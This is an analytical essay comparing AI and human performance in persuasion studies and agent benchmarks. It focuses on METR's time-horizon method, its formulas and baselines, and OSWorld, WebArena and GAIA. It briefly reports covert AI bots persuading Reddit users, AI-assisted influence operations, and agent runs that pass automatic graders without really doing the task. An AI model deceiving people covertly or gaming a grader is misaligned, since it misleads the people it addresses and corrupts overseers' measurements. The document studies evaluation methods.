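A polling error of four points would easily hide a shift of that size, even on the generous assumption that everyone who replied had a full conversation. We should therefore expect no visible swing even if AI is as persuasive outside the laboratory as inside it.

Foreign influence operations provide better evidence that AI does not solve the problem of finding an audience. In its first report on operations that used its models, OpenAI described five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But that report dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the models that beat expert persuaders two years later.

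In a more recent example, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China. Tadepalli plausibly doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, but cites no measurement of their effect.

Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants volunteer their attention and treat the AI as a trusted source by default. If that is right, the effects are missing because arguing well is a small part of political influence, for people as well as for AI, and not because AI argues badly.

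Some results from outside the laboratory also suggest that AI's persuasive skill can transfer. The covert bots on r/ChangeMyView were better at changing minds than nearly all the forum's human members, and the sales model Javo matched human staff on shopping and travel websites. In both cases, people had come looking for a conversation. Debt collectors call people who would rather not talk, and there the AI caller did worse than humans, though it was a much older and simpler system than the other two. These few cases fit the idea that AI does best when it does not have to win people's attention first, but the systems differ so much that other explanations are possible.

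### Campaigns that texted voters

The best place to look for counter-evidence is the campaigns that used AI for two-way text conversations in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports, for example, that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters even though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI." Such systems work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. They sometimes try to change voters' minds, but they also record what voters care about, so a conversation can be useful to a campaign even if it persuades nobody.

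The campaign with the 1.7 percent response rate also reported that 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, if 100,000 people were texted, about 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would stay that long. Tadepalli considers this far from powerful, which is a fair description of its reach. But the few who stayed were engaged for longer than the typical paid conversation in the laboratory, although an hour of occasional texting may involve less reading than 14 minutes of continuous chat.

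The low response rate may reflect people's dislike of campaign texts more than any weakness of the AI. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people who work in political texting expected AI to revolutionise campaigns, while others thought texts were a limited and annoying tool that AI would not improve. A response rate for human volunteers texting the same voters would help to separate the two explanations for the low rate.

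Companies that sell these systems have an interest in describing them as effective. Aaron Sheeks, the chief executive of one such company, Akillion, told NPR that its goal was to "put the microphone back in the hand of the voter", which describes the product's purpose but is not evidence that it wins votes. Counts of messages and replies are also weak evidence, because the voters who reply may be the ones who already support the candidate.

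A campaign could compare AI and human persuaders by randomly dividing its list of voters into three groups. One would get texts from an AI, another would get texts from human volunteers, and the third would get none. Some weeks later, researchers would survey all three groups and compare everyone on the list, including those who never replied to the texts, so that the results would also reflect whether people read the messages.

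## How agent tests use expert working time as the human baseline

In most of the persuasion studies, human persuaders and an AI do the same job, and researchers compare their scores. The best-known measure of AI agency instead uses people's working time to measure how difficult tasks are. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, then works out how long a task has to take them before an AI agent fails half the time. That length, in human working time, is the agent's time horizon. There is no human score for the agent to beat, so a two-hour horizon doesn't show that an agent is better or worse than a professional.

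### From timed attempts to a time horizon

The first version of the test, by Kwa and colleagues, had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six of them take a professional 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out a shell script from four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are machine learning problems with a fixed length of eight hours. METR (2026) later expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

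The baseliners mostly attended universities ranked in the world's top 100. METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The first set of tasks took more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of their time. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts:

*human time = (time 1 × time 2 × … × time n)^(1/n)*

If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean gives a very slow attempt less influence. The calculation leaves out failed attempts, which made up about half of all attempts on the tasks longer than a minute.

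The agent then attempts each task several times (six in METR's current procedure), and staff look for runs in which it passed the automatic grader without really doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time:

*P = σ(β × (log h − log t))*

- *P* is the predicted probability that the agent completes the task.
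- *t* is the human time for the task.
- *h* is the agent's 50 percent time horizon.
- *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
- *σ* is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

*t* comes from the baseliners, while *h* and *β* are fitted to the agent's successes and failures. When a task is as long as the horizon, *t* equals *h*, the part in brackets is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so the curve crosses 50 percent at a task length of *h*.

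If *β* is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula simplifies to *P = h ÷ (h + t)*. An agent with a two-hour horizon would then complete 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon would be a quarter of its 50 percent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones, so the real curves were about this steep or slightly flatter.

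Some tasks closely resemble each other, and an agent that can do one can often do the rest. Kwa and colleagues therefore weight each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of four tasks counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

### What "two hours" means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go. Human working time is also only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for an AI, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time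 on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human in this measure is a low-context worker, someone skilled but new to the project. To test how much context matters, Kwa and colleagues used a small set of real issues from METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers did. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would.

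At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. Both times are valid baselines, and the more useful one depends on who would otherwise do the work. The contractor's time is more useful to a company deciding whether to hire a freelancer for a small repair. If the company instead hopes to replace an engineer who has worked on the same product for years, a two-hour horizon based on contractors' time is much less impressive. The exact ratios may not apply elsewhere, since they come from a few issues in one organisation's code.

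The gap between the two kinds of worker should also shrink as tasks get longer, because contractors learn about a project while they work on it. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work (167 hours) as a milestone for AI partly because new employees finish settling in at around that point.

The choice of people for the baseline can even change how fast AI seems to be improving. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems whose time estimates assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours learning the code. On these tasks the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the estimates were shorter than the time METR's contractors would need, especially on the easiest problems. This would make the horizons of weaker models too low and exaggerate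 the improvement in later models.

METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people could do them separately. By the same rule, an AI that holds 14-minute conversations with a million voters is doing a 14-minute task, even if the campaign lasts for months. Planning the campaign and changing the message as results come in would be a long task.

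### A horizon of about a working week

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with tasks that METR expected to take people far longer than those in the earlier set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. This figure is presumably the 50 percent horizon. The length of tasks the best models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

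Doubling every 3.6 months means growth of about ten times a year, which is much faster than the long-run trend. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 207 days for this period, or growth of about 3.4 times a year. In 2025, they projected from the long-run trend that AI would reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031, but noted that the faster recent trend could bring it much sooner. From 40 hours in November 2026, two more doublings at the new rate would bring the horizon to about a month by the middle of 2027.

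The 5- to 18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers equals 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 8 to 15 months of progress at the new rate. So even if the chart's use of contractors makes AI look much more capable than it is, agents would make up the difference in little more than a year if the trend continued.

### Human times that nobody measured

Timing people on a week-long task takes many hours. Four successful attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours, about 6 percent of all the time that baseliners spent on the first set of tasks, and failed attempts would add to that. METR has therefore relied more on estimates as its tasks have got longer. Researchers estimated the human time for 21 of the 169 tasks in the first set, or about 12 percent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that an expert's figure replaced the measured time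 for 29 percent of the tasks in the set of 228. The two counts may define an estimate slightly differently. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November set are estimates.

For many of the tasks that now matter most, then, the human baseline is an expert's estimate of how long the work would take. Such estimates may be reasonably accurate, but they are weaker evidence than measured times, because people often misjudge how long a project will take and it is hard to check an estimate for a task that nobody has finished.

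Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in March 2026 that long tasks more often had "guesstimated" human times, and did not take the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 literally. The horizon's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the model could do nearly every task in the set. In May, METR added a warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had. The longer tasks in the November set address that limit but rely more on estimated human times.

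Errors in the human times affect the estimated time horizons more than their doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human times instead of treating them as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would be longer or shorter by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts made the horizons 28 to 47 percent longer.

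This supports Kwa and colleagues' statement that they trusted the slope of the trend more than the horizon of any one model. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles but the rate of growth stays the same. An error that affects only the longest tasks is more serious, because those tasks determine the horizons of the newest models. If METR measured the short tasks correctly but overestimated the long ones, recent progress would look faster than it was.

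METR could also have underestimated the newest models' time horizons. This would happen if it gave its hardest tasks to its best baseliners, because their times on those tasks would be shorter than a typical professional's. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR did this.

### A kink between two and thirty minutes

METR's formula assumes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 should be as big a step for an AI as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because each is a tenfold increase. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models.

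They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve that the data could bend:

*P = σ(α − β × f(log t))*

Here *α* is a model's overall ability, and *f* converts human time into difficulty for an AI. A more detailed version also gives each task its own difficulty, which the statisticians estimated from which models succeeded at it. Two tasks that take humans the same time can then differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, as the GPT-5 results suggest they do.

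The curve was close to a straight line over most of its length, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that took people longer were hardly more difficult for AI. A model's horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with only a small improvement in ability, while the next tenfold increase would require a much larger improvement. Nguyen and Fithian fitted their models to part of the data and used them to predict the rest. Overall, the models predicted success better than the standard method did.

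The finding affects how to interpret earlier progress more than recent progress. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, at the lower end of the flat stretch, so some of the rapid growth after GPT-4 may have been easier than the chart suggests. The horizons of leading models in 2026 are well above 30 minutes, where the usual assumption fits better. However, the data end with a model METR added in May 2026, so the analysis can't show whether the line stays straight for tasks that take a week.

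The statisticians don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They want METR to publish plots showing how well human time predicts difficulty alongside the horizons, especially for longer tasks and for fields other than software. METR had already found in a research note that giving every model the same value of *β* improved predictions, and the new analysis confirmed this. In the same note, METR also tried flexible curves without success, probably because it fitted a separate curve to each model.

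### Tasks with no answer key

A more basic criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy. They come with clear instructions and a program that can check the result, but real work often has neither. The criticism matters because people draw large conclusions from METR's chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes social media posts that use the chart to suggest AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers.

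METR largely accepts the criticism. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. OpenAI's o1 gave up too early in half of a sample of 32 failed runs. Agents also struggled when they had to seek out information or got no clear feedback. METR later found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic grader.

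In its defence, METR points out that agents improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, so messiness seemed to delay progress rather than stop it. This is reasonable evidence, but even the messier half was scored automatically, so the comparison couldn't show whether agents were improving as quickly at work that only a person can judge.

The November update included tasks of that kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged whether the tests would be useful. Faisal quotes METR as rating Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. METR's rating is slightly more favourable and is the better guide,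 since it comes from the people who judged the designs. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

In the AI-designed tests, METR's researchers set the standard and decide whether the model has met it, whereas baseliners supply human times. The researchers ask whether they would want to use the result, which is stricter than asking whether a contractor new to the field could have done as well. A model rated just above that standard might outperform most professionals. In the philosophy task, by contrast, the models' performance can be compared directly with people's, as in a persuasion study.

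There are too few judgment tasks to show much about how quickly models are improving at such work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, told MIT Technology Review that researchers needed to do much more to fully understand these abilities, according to Newsroom America.

### OpenAI's agents on its own research

In November, two days before METR's update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported how well coding agents did at tasks from the company's own researchers, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help. The last column of the table is a rough calculation of what METR's formula would predict for an agent with a 40-hour horizon, assuming its 80 percent horizon is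 four to six times shorter.

| Estimated human effort | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 | Prediction from a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 88–93% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 82–88% |

Fitting the same formula to the two October figures gives OpenAI's agents a 50 percent horizon of about 2.2 hours on in-house work. A 40-hour week is about 18 times as long. With only two figures to fit, the true ratio could easily be 10 or 30, but it is clearly large.

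Differences in context could explain much of the 18-fold gap. OpenAI's time estimates presumably describe researchers who already know their projects and, like METR's maintainers, could finish in two hours what would take an outsider much longer. If they were five times as fast as an outsider, the gap would shrink to less than fourfold, and if they were 18 times as fast, it would disappear. The difference in human baselines might therefore account for anything from a little over half of the gap (on a logarithmic scale) to all of it. But these ratios come from a few issues in METR's code, and research at OpenAI may be quite different.

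The type of task mattered too. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. That 54-point gap is far larger than the 11-point gap between the two length bands. With the same agents, a company whose researchers mostly needed help with monitoring would measure a much longer horizon than one whose researchers mostly needed help writing that kind of code.

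The choice of model probably explains less of the gap. If the typical in-house task went to a model four months behind the best one METR tested, that lag would account for about a twofold difference at the current rate of progress, which would be a noticeable part of the gap but far from all of it.

OpenAI also didn't count an agent as successful if it needed help, which is a strict standard because a human researcher who asks a colleague a question has still done the job. In its previous report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks taking a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with the November figures because the intern works under human direction. According to The Rundown AI, the September report showed that people had to step in during more than half of the successful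 tasks that took four to eight hours. The report's success charts also left out uncertain outcomes, which could make agents look better than they were if many of those outcomes were failures.

Some in-house research tasks may have been impossible for any researcher, human or AI, for example because the idea behind an experiment was wrong. A success rate of 46 percent on the in-house tasks therefore doesn't mean that a human researcher would have completed the other 54 percent. METR's timed tasks don't have this problem, since at least one person has completed each of them.

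### Whether the chart is wrong

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the figures from OpenAI and similar ones from Google to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work. Naam finds that, at an 80 percent success rate, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times the in-house horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. Faisal gives the in-house horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

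Naam estimated the METR side of this comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so any error in the conversion carries over into the estimate. Still, the OpenAI figure is consistent with the calculation above. The curve that gives a 50 percent horizon of 2.2 hours also gives an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes.

Naam also argues that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than forecasts predict, and points to the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI between June and October. The data in the table seem to support this only in part. Fitted in the same way, the March figures give a 50 percent horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 13 minutes. By October the 50 percent horizon was 2.6 times as long, doubling roughly every five months, while the 80 percent horizon had hardly changed. Agents seem to have become much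 better at sometimes finishing long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. But the 80 percent figures are for tasks far shorter than the two to eight hours in the data, so they depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

Naam is right that a one-week horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a week of an experienced researcher's work. METR likewise says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do eight hours of a high-context professional's normal work. The in-house results are strong evidence against the popular interpretation of the chart, but weaker evidence against the measurements, because OpenAI and METR used different tasks, different rules for success and probably different people as the baseline.

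## The human testers scored by the same rule as the agents

METR's chart shows a time horizon for each agent but not for the baseliners, whose working times supply its scale. Kwa and colleagues calculated one for the baseliners in an appendix, treating them like another AI model and counting failed attempts as well as successful ones. The task length at which half the attempts succeeded was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours on each task.

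At face value, this means that agents overtook skilled professionals in 2025. GPT-5, which METR added to its chart that August, had a horizon of about 2.3 hours. Its lead was not statistically secure, because its confidence interval of 68 to 281 minutes included the baseliners' figure. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5, added in December, was 110 to 1,268 minutes, entirely above the baseliners' figure. In January 2026, METR raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon to 214 minutes using a larger set of tasks. But the human figure comes from the original set, so GPT-5's original result is the fairer comparison.

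### Why the baseliners failed

Kwa and colleagues think 1.5 hours is artificially low, mainly because of how METR paid people. Baseliners earned bonuses for completing a task and for completing it faster than other baseliners. Someone who realised a task would take all day could therefore earn more by guessing, or by giving up and starting another.

This incentive could be strong. Suppose the bonus is one unit per hour of a task's length, and a baseliner has a 30 percent chance of finishing an eight-hour task but an 80 percent chance of finishing a two-hour one. Eight hours on the long task would earn an average of 2.4 units (0.3 × 8), while the same time spent on four short tasks would earn an average of 6.4 (4 × 0.8 × 2).

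Some baseliners also lacked the expertise for a task, and others stopped for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. METR wanted successful attempts it could time, so it had little reason to discourage any of this.

These are good reasons to think that the human horizon is too low, but they don't show by how much. Excusing only the people who gave up would also raise a problem of fairness, because agents such as OpenAI's o1 gave up early too, and METR counted those runs as failures. The best defence of treating them differently is that a baseliner could earn more elsewhere, while the agent had no such alternative. That defence doesn't cover failures caused by missing expertise. Expertise is a real limit on what one person can do, and a model with broad knowledge has a real advantage there.

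METR's choice of tasks and pass marks may have affected the human results too. It dropped any of the shortest tasks that more than one baseliner failed, which helps explain why people succeeded in 95 percent of their attempts at the rest. On the eight-hour machine learning tasks, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours, so roughly half of those people must fall below it.

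### What counting only successes does to the times

Leaving out failed attempts makes METR's task lengths too short. Suppose four people attempt a task. Two finish it, in two and three hours, and the other two give up but would have needed 8 and 12 hours. The geometric mean is about 2.4 hours for the successful attempts and would be about 4.9 hours for all four. An agent that completes the task therefore gets credit for about half the task length it should.

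The bias therefore makes agents look less capable than they are. It is largest on the longer tasks, where often fewer than half of human attempts succeeded, so Kwa and colleagues warn that they may also be underestimating how fast agents are improving.

A statistical method called survival analysis could include the failed attempts. If someone abandoned a task after three hours, it would treat that as evidence that the task takes that person more than three hours. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) accepts that this would lengthen the measured times, but defends leaving the failures out because people so often failed for irrelevant reasons.

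Random error in the human times has the opposite effect on the most capable models, making their horizons look longer. METR (2026) estimated in March that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. With errors that large, the tasks that seem longest will tend to be ones whose times were overestimated. METR's simulation suggested that correcting for this would cut the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 to about 7.6 hours, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 percent. If this correction can simply be combined with the 28 to 47 percent that ErnestScribbler added for failed attempts, the horizon returns to 10 or 11 hours, so the two errors could nearly cancel for the strongest models.

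Counting only successes also lowers the horizon that we should expect baseliners to have. Kwa and colleagues expected about eight hours, since half of the people who get eight hours should finish a task that typically takes eight. But METR would calculate that task's length from the faster half alone. If people's times vary as much as METR's March estimate implies, the recorded length would be roughly

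*8 hours × e^(−0.78 × √(2 ÷ π)) = 4.3 hours*

Here 0.78 is the standard deviation of the logarithm of people's times, and the average of the faster half lies √(2 ÷ π), or about 0.8, standard deviations below the overall average. So even baseliners who worked hard for the full eight hours would have a horizon of about 4.3 hours by METR's rule. Poor incentives and missing expertise then have to explain only the gap between 1.5 hours and about four, which is much smaller than the gap between 1.5 and eight.

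### The length at which people become more reliable

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using the baseliners' success rates despite their faults. It would measure an AI by the longest task on which the AI is at least as reliable as the baseliners.

The argument is that a fixed success rate of 50 percent has no connection to what people achieve. If METR's human curve continued beyond the tasks METR tested, baseliners would complete only about 7 percent of tasks that take a working month (167 hours). (The post gives 3 percent, apparently for a calendar month of round-the-clock work.) It would be odd to wait for an AI to complete half of these month-long tasks before calling it human-level.

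According to the post, whether a competent professional can finish a long job, given the time, depends on why the job is long, although many people assume that length doesn't matter. A month of routine programming is a series of manageable steps, but a month-long attempt to prove a difficult theorem may fail. Nobody knows which kind of month-long task METR's trend would lead to.

To find the new measure, take METR's formula for an agent and the same formula for the baseliners, with logarithms in base 2:

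*AI's success rate = σ(a × (log₂ A − log₂ t))*

*baseliners' success rate = σ(b × (log₂ B − log₂ t))*

*A* and *B* are the 50 percent horizons of the AI and the baseliners, *a* and *b* are the slopes of their curves, and *t* is the length of the task. The function σ always rises as the number inside it rises, so the two success rates are equal only when the numbers inside are equal:

*a × (log₂ A − log₂ t) = b × (log₂ B − log₂ t)*

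Collecting the terms in *t* gives the length at which the curves cross:

*log₂ t = (a × log₂ A − b × log₂ B) ÷ (a − b)*

The post puts the crossing for GPT-5 at 269 minutes, or about 4.5 hours. With horizons of 2.3 hours for GPT-5 and 1.5 hours for the baseliners, and an assumed slope of 0.6 for GPT-5, we can work out the slope that the baseliners must have:

*b = 0.6 × log₂(4.5 ÷ 2.3) ÷ log₂(4.5 ÷ 1.5) = 0.37*

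These are close to the slopes the post takes from METR's own fits, 0.58 for GPT-5 and 0.39 for the baseliners. The two curves give the following success rates.

| Task length | GPT-5 | Baseliners |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 79% | 64% |
| 1.5 hours | 59% | 50% |
| 2.3 hours | 50% | 44% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 29% |

GPT-5 does much better than the human baseliners on short tasks, but its odds of success fall faster as tasks get longer. Each time task length doubles, GPT-5's odds fall by 45 percent and the baseliners' by 31 percent. The baseliners overtake GPT-5 at a task length of 4.5 hours, where both fail nearly two times in three.

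The crossing point measures something different from METR's horizon. An employer choosing between an agent and a contractor could reasonably want to know which is more likely to finish. But if a job must be done correctly almost every time, it doesn't help much to know that people also fail. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more, and the post also says that a fixed success rate is more useful in such cases.

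### Almost any length, or 36 minutes

The formula for the crossing divides by the difference between the two slopes, so the result can grow without limit as the slopes become more alike. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40, close to the baseliners' 0.38, and its crossing came out at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The crossing for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model that appeared on METR's chart a month earlier, was 440 minutes.

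The post warns against taking the larger number literally. The sensible interpretation is that Claude Opus 4.5 was on average more reliable than the baseliners at every task length METR tested.

The post then tests how far this depends on the baseliners' poor incentives. On METR's human curve, they have a 22 percent chance of completing a 16-hour task. If better-motivated people had a 50 percent chance, Claude would be ahead only on tasks of up to 35.9 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on tasks of up to 39.4 minutes. The table shows approximate success rates, calculated from the post's figures.

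| Task length | Claude Opus 4.5 | Baseliners as measured | Better-motivated people (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% | 74% | 82% |
| 36 minutes | 77% | 64% | 77% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 47% | 68% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 29% | 56% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 22% | 50% |

Claude, unchanged between the two comparisons, leads by 11 to 16 points at every task length in the third column but trails on all the longer tasks in the fourth.

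The 35.9-minute figure is fragile too. The post changes only the slope of the human curve, so an assumption about 16-hour tasks also raises people's success on 36-minute tasks from 64 to 77 percent. METR's main complaint was that baseliners abandoned long tasks. Better pay might raise success on short tasks much less, in which case Claude could keep its lead on tasks longer than 35.9 minutes. The two curves are also very close around this point, so an error of three percentage points in either would move the crossing to about 16 or 80 minutes. An error of that size is quite possible, given the kink that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

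The figure of 444 billion minutes is partly a result of Claude's weaknesses. According to the post, Claude was slightly less reliable on short tasks than OpenAI's recent models. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which can raise a model's predicted success on long ones. METR demonstrated this by replacing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, which lowered the model's 50 percent horizon from 12 hours to nine. A measure that depends on small differences in slope is especially sensitive to this effect.

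Until March 2026, an error in METR's method also made every curve slightly too shallow, and the post's figures for Claude match those from before the correction. METR found that one slope shared by all the AI models predicted new results better than a separate slope for each. If the baseliners had the same slope too, the curves would never cross, and GPT-5, with its longer 50 percent horizon, would have been ahead of the baseliners at every task length, including eight hours. METR's test did not include people, so the baseliners' curve may really be flatter.

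### One model compared with a mixture of people

The baseliners' curve could be flatter simply because it combines attempts by many people, while an agent's curve describes repeated attempts by a single model. Some of the people were working in their own field, and others, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, lacked the relevant expertise.

Suppose that half of the human attempts came from specialists with an eight-hour horizon and half from people without the relevant expertise, with a 20-minute horizon, and that both groups had the same slope as GPT-5, 0.6. Together they would complete 67 percent of half-hour tasks, 51 percent of 1.5-hour tasks and 28 percent of eight-hour tasks. These rates are nearly the same as the baseliners' actual rates in the comparison with GPT-5, which were 64, 50 and 29 percent.

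The specialists in the example are more reliable than GPT-5 at every task length, because their curve has the same slope and a longer horizon. GPT-5 still beats the average of the two groups on tasks of up to about four hours. A company that can choose whom to hire should compare GPT-5 with the specialists, and it can learn very little about them from the pooled curve.

METR could learn more from its existing attempts by reviewing the screen and voice recordings it made to prevent cheating. Reviewers could sort the failures into people who ran out of time, people who lacked the knowledge and people who left for a better-paid task. For new attempts, METR could pay the same hourly rate for the whole eight hours and a bonus only for finishing the assigned task. Long tasks need new attempts most, because when METR enlarged its set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of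 the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

### What a stronger baseline is worth

In the persuasion experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, replacing random laypeople with elite debaters removed about 44 percent of AI's lead, but AI still won. For Claude Opus 4.5, motivating the baseliners better could be enough on its own to reverse the result on all tasks longer than about half an hour. The human baseline therefore mattered more for agents than for persuaders in early 2026, at least for who was ahead. The comparison isn't exact, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured how their debaters performed, while nobody has measured how better-motivated baseliners would perform.

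The difference amounts to about a year of agent progress, if the agents' horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A 50 percent success rate on 16-hour tasks is, by definition, a 16-hour horizon. That is about ten times the horizon measured for the baseliners, and agents need 3.3 doublings to improve tenfold.

Faisal reports a working-week horizon for November 2026, which is longer than even 16 hours. The comparison is loose because the newer tasks are different, but if it is roughly right, doubling the baseliners' success on the longest original tasks would no longer put them ahead at the 50 percent mark.

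The post reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It projected that AI would become more reliable than the measured baseliners at every task length by September 2026, and more reliable than the better-motivated ones by the end of December. If people could complete 80 percent of 16-hour tasks, the date would move only to April 2027. These dates deserve little confidence because they assume that progress will keep accelerating toward a point where AI leads at every length, and the post's evidence for that changes with the choice of models. The 80 percent case also requires human success rates to fall so slowly with task length that people would have an even chance of completing a task lasting about 28 working years, far longer than any task METR has timed.

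## Agent tests with ordinary computer users or blind comparison with professionals

METR's human baselines come from professionals who work for hours, while most persuasion studies used crowd workers who spent minutes. Some agent tests are closer to the persuasion studies. In OSWorld, WebArena and GAIA, the human testers were students or paid annotators, and the tasks are everyday computer tasks that people finish in minutes. GDPval also compares AI with professionals, but graders choose blind between an AI's work and a person's instead of applying a pass mark. If agents looked weak only because of expert baselines, long tasks and pass marks, they should look much stronger in these tests.

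### Everyday computer tasks

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks for agents in ordinary software such as a browser, an email program and a spreadsheet. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) consists of working copies of a shop, a forum and other websites, with 812 tasks such as finding out when the user last bought shampoo. The 466 questions in *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) have short answers that take some searching, such as how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial. Almost all the scoring is pass or fail.

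| Test | Human testers | Human time per task | Human success | Best AI in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Computer science students new to the software | 112 seconds (median) | 72.4% | 12.2% |
| WebArena | Five computer science graduate students | 110 seconds (average) | 78.2% | 14.4% |
| GAIA | Paid annotators in the US, with degrees | 7 to 18 minutes (average, by difficulty) | 92% | 15% |

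The AI systems were at least 60 points behind. The tasks were short and the people had no special expertise in them, so long tasks and expert baselines can't explain the gap. In the same period, GPT-4 was beating crowd workers in live debates when it had personal information about them. The contrast between persuasion and agency in 2023 and 2024 was therefore real, even with fairly similar human baselines.

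Agents struggled partly because they had to use screens designed for people. In OSWorld, they often misjudged where to click, and unexpected windows confused them. Their success also varied much more with the type of software than the students' did. The students succeeded in 70 to 75 percent of tasks in every category, while the best version of GPT-4 succeeded in 3 to 27 percent, depending on the category.

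The human scores are less precise than they look. Xie and colleagues don't say how many students they tested, and people who used the software regularly would presumably have done better. Xie and colleagues also had their students try 100 WebArena tasks, and the students completed 88 percent, with a median time of 35 seconds. An agent that scored 83 percent would therefore beat Zhou and colleagues' graduate students but lose to Xie and colleagues' students.

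Zhou and colleagues found that half of their students' failures on WebArena were slips, such as giving a distance when the task asked for a travel time. The students also recognised every task that was impossible by design. This weakens the claim in *WebATLAS* (2025) that the lower WebArena figure is a sign that many tasks are impossible.

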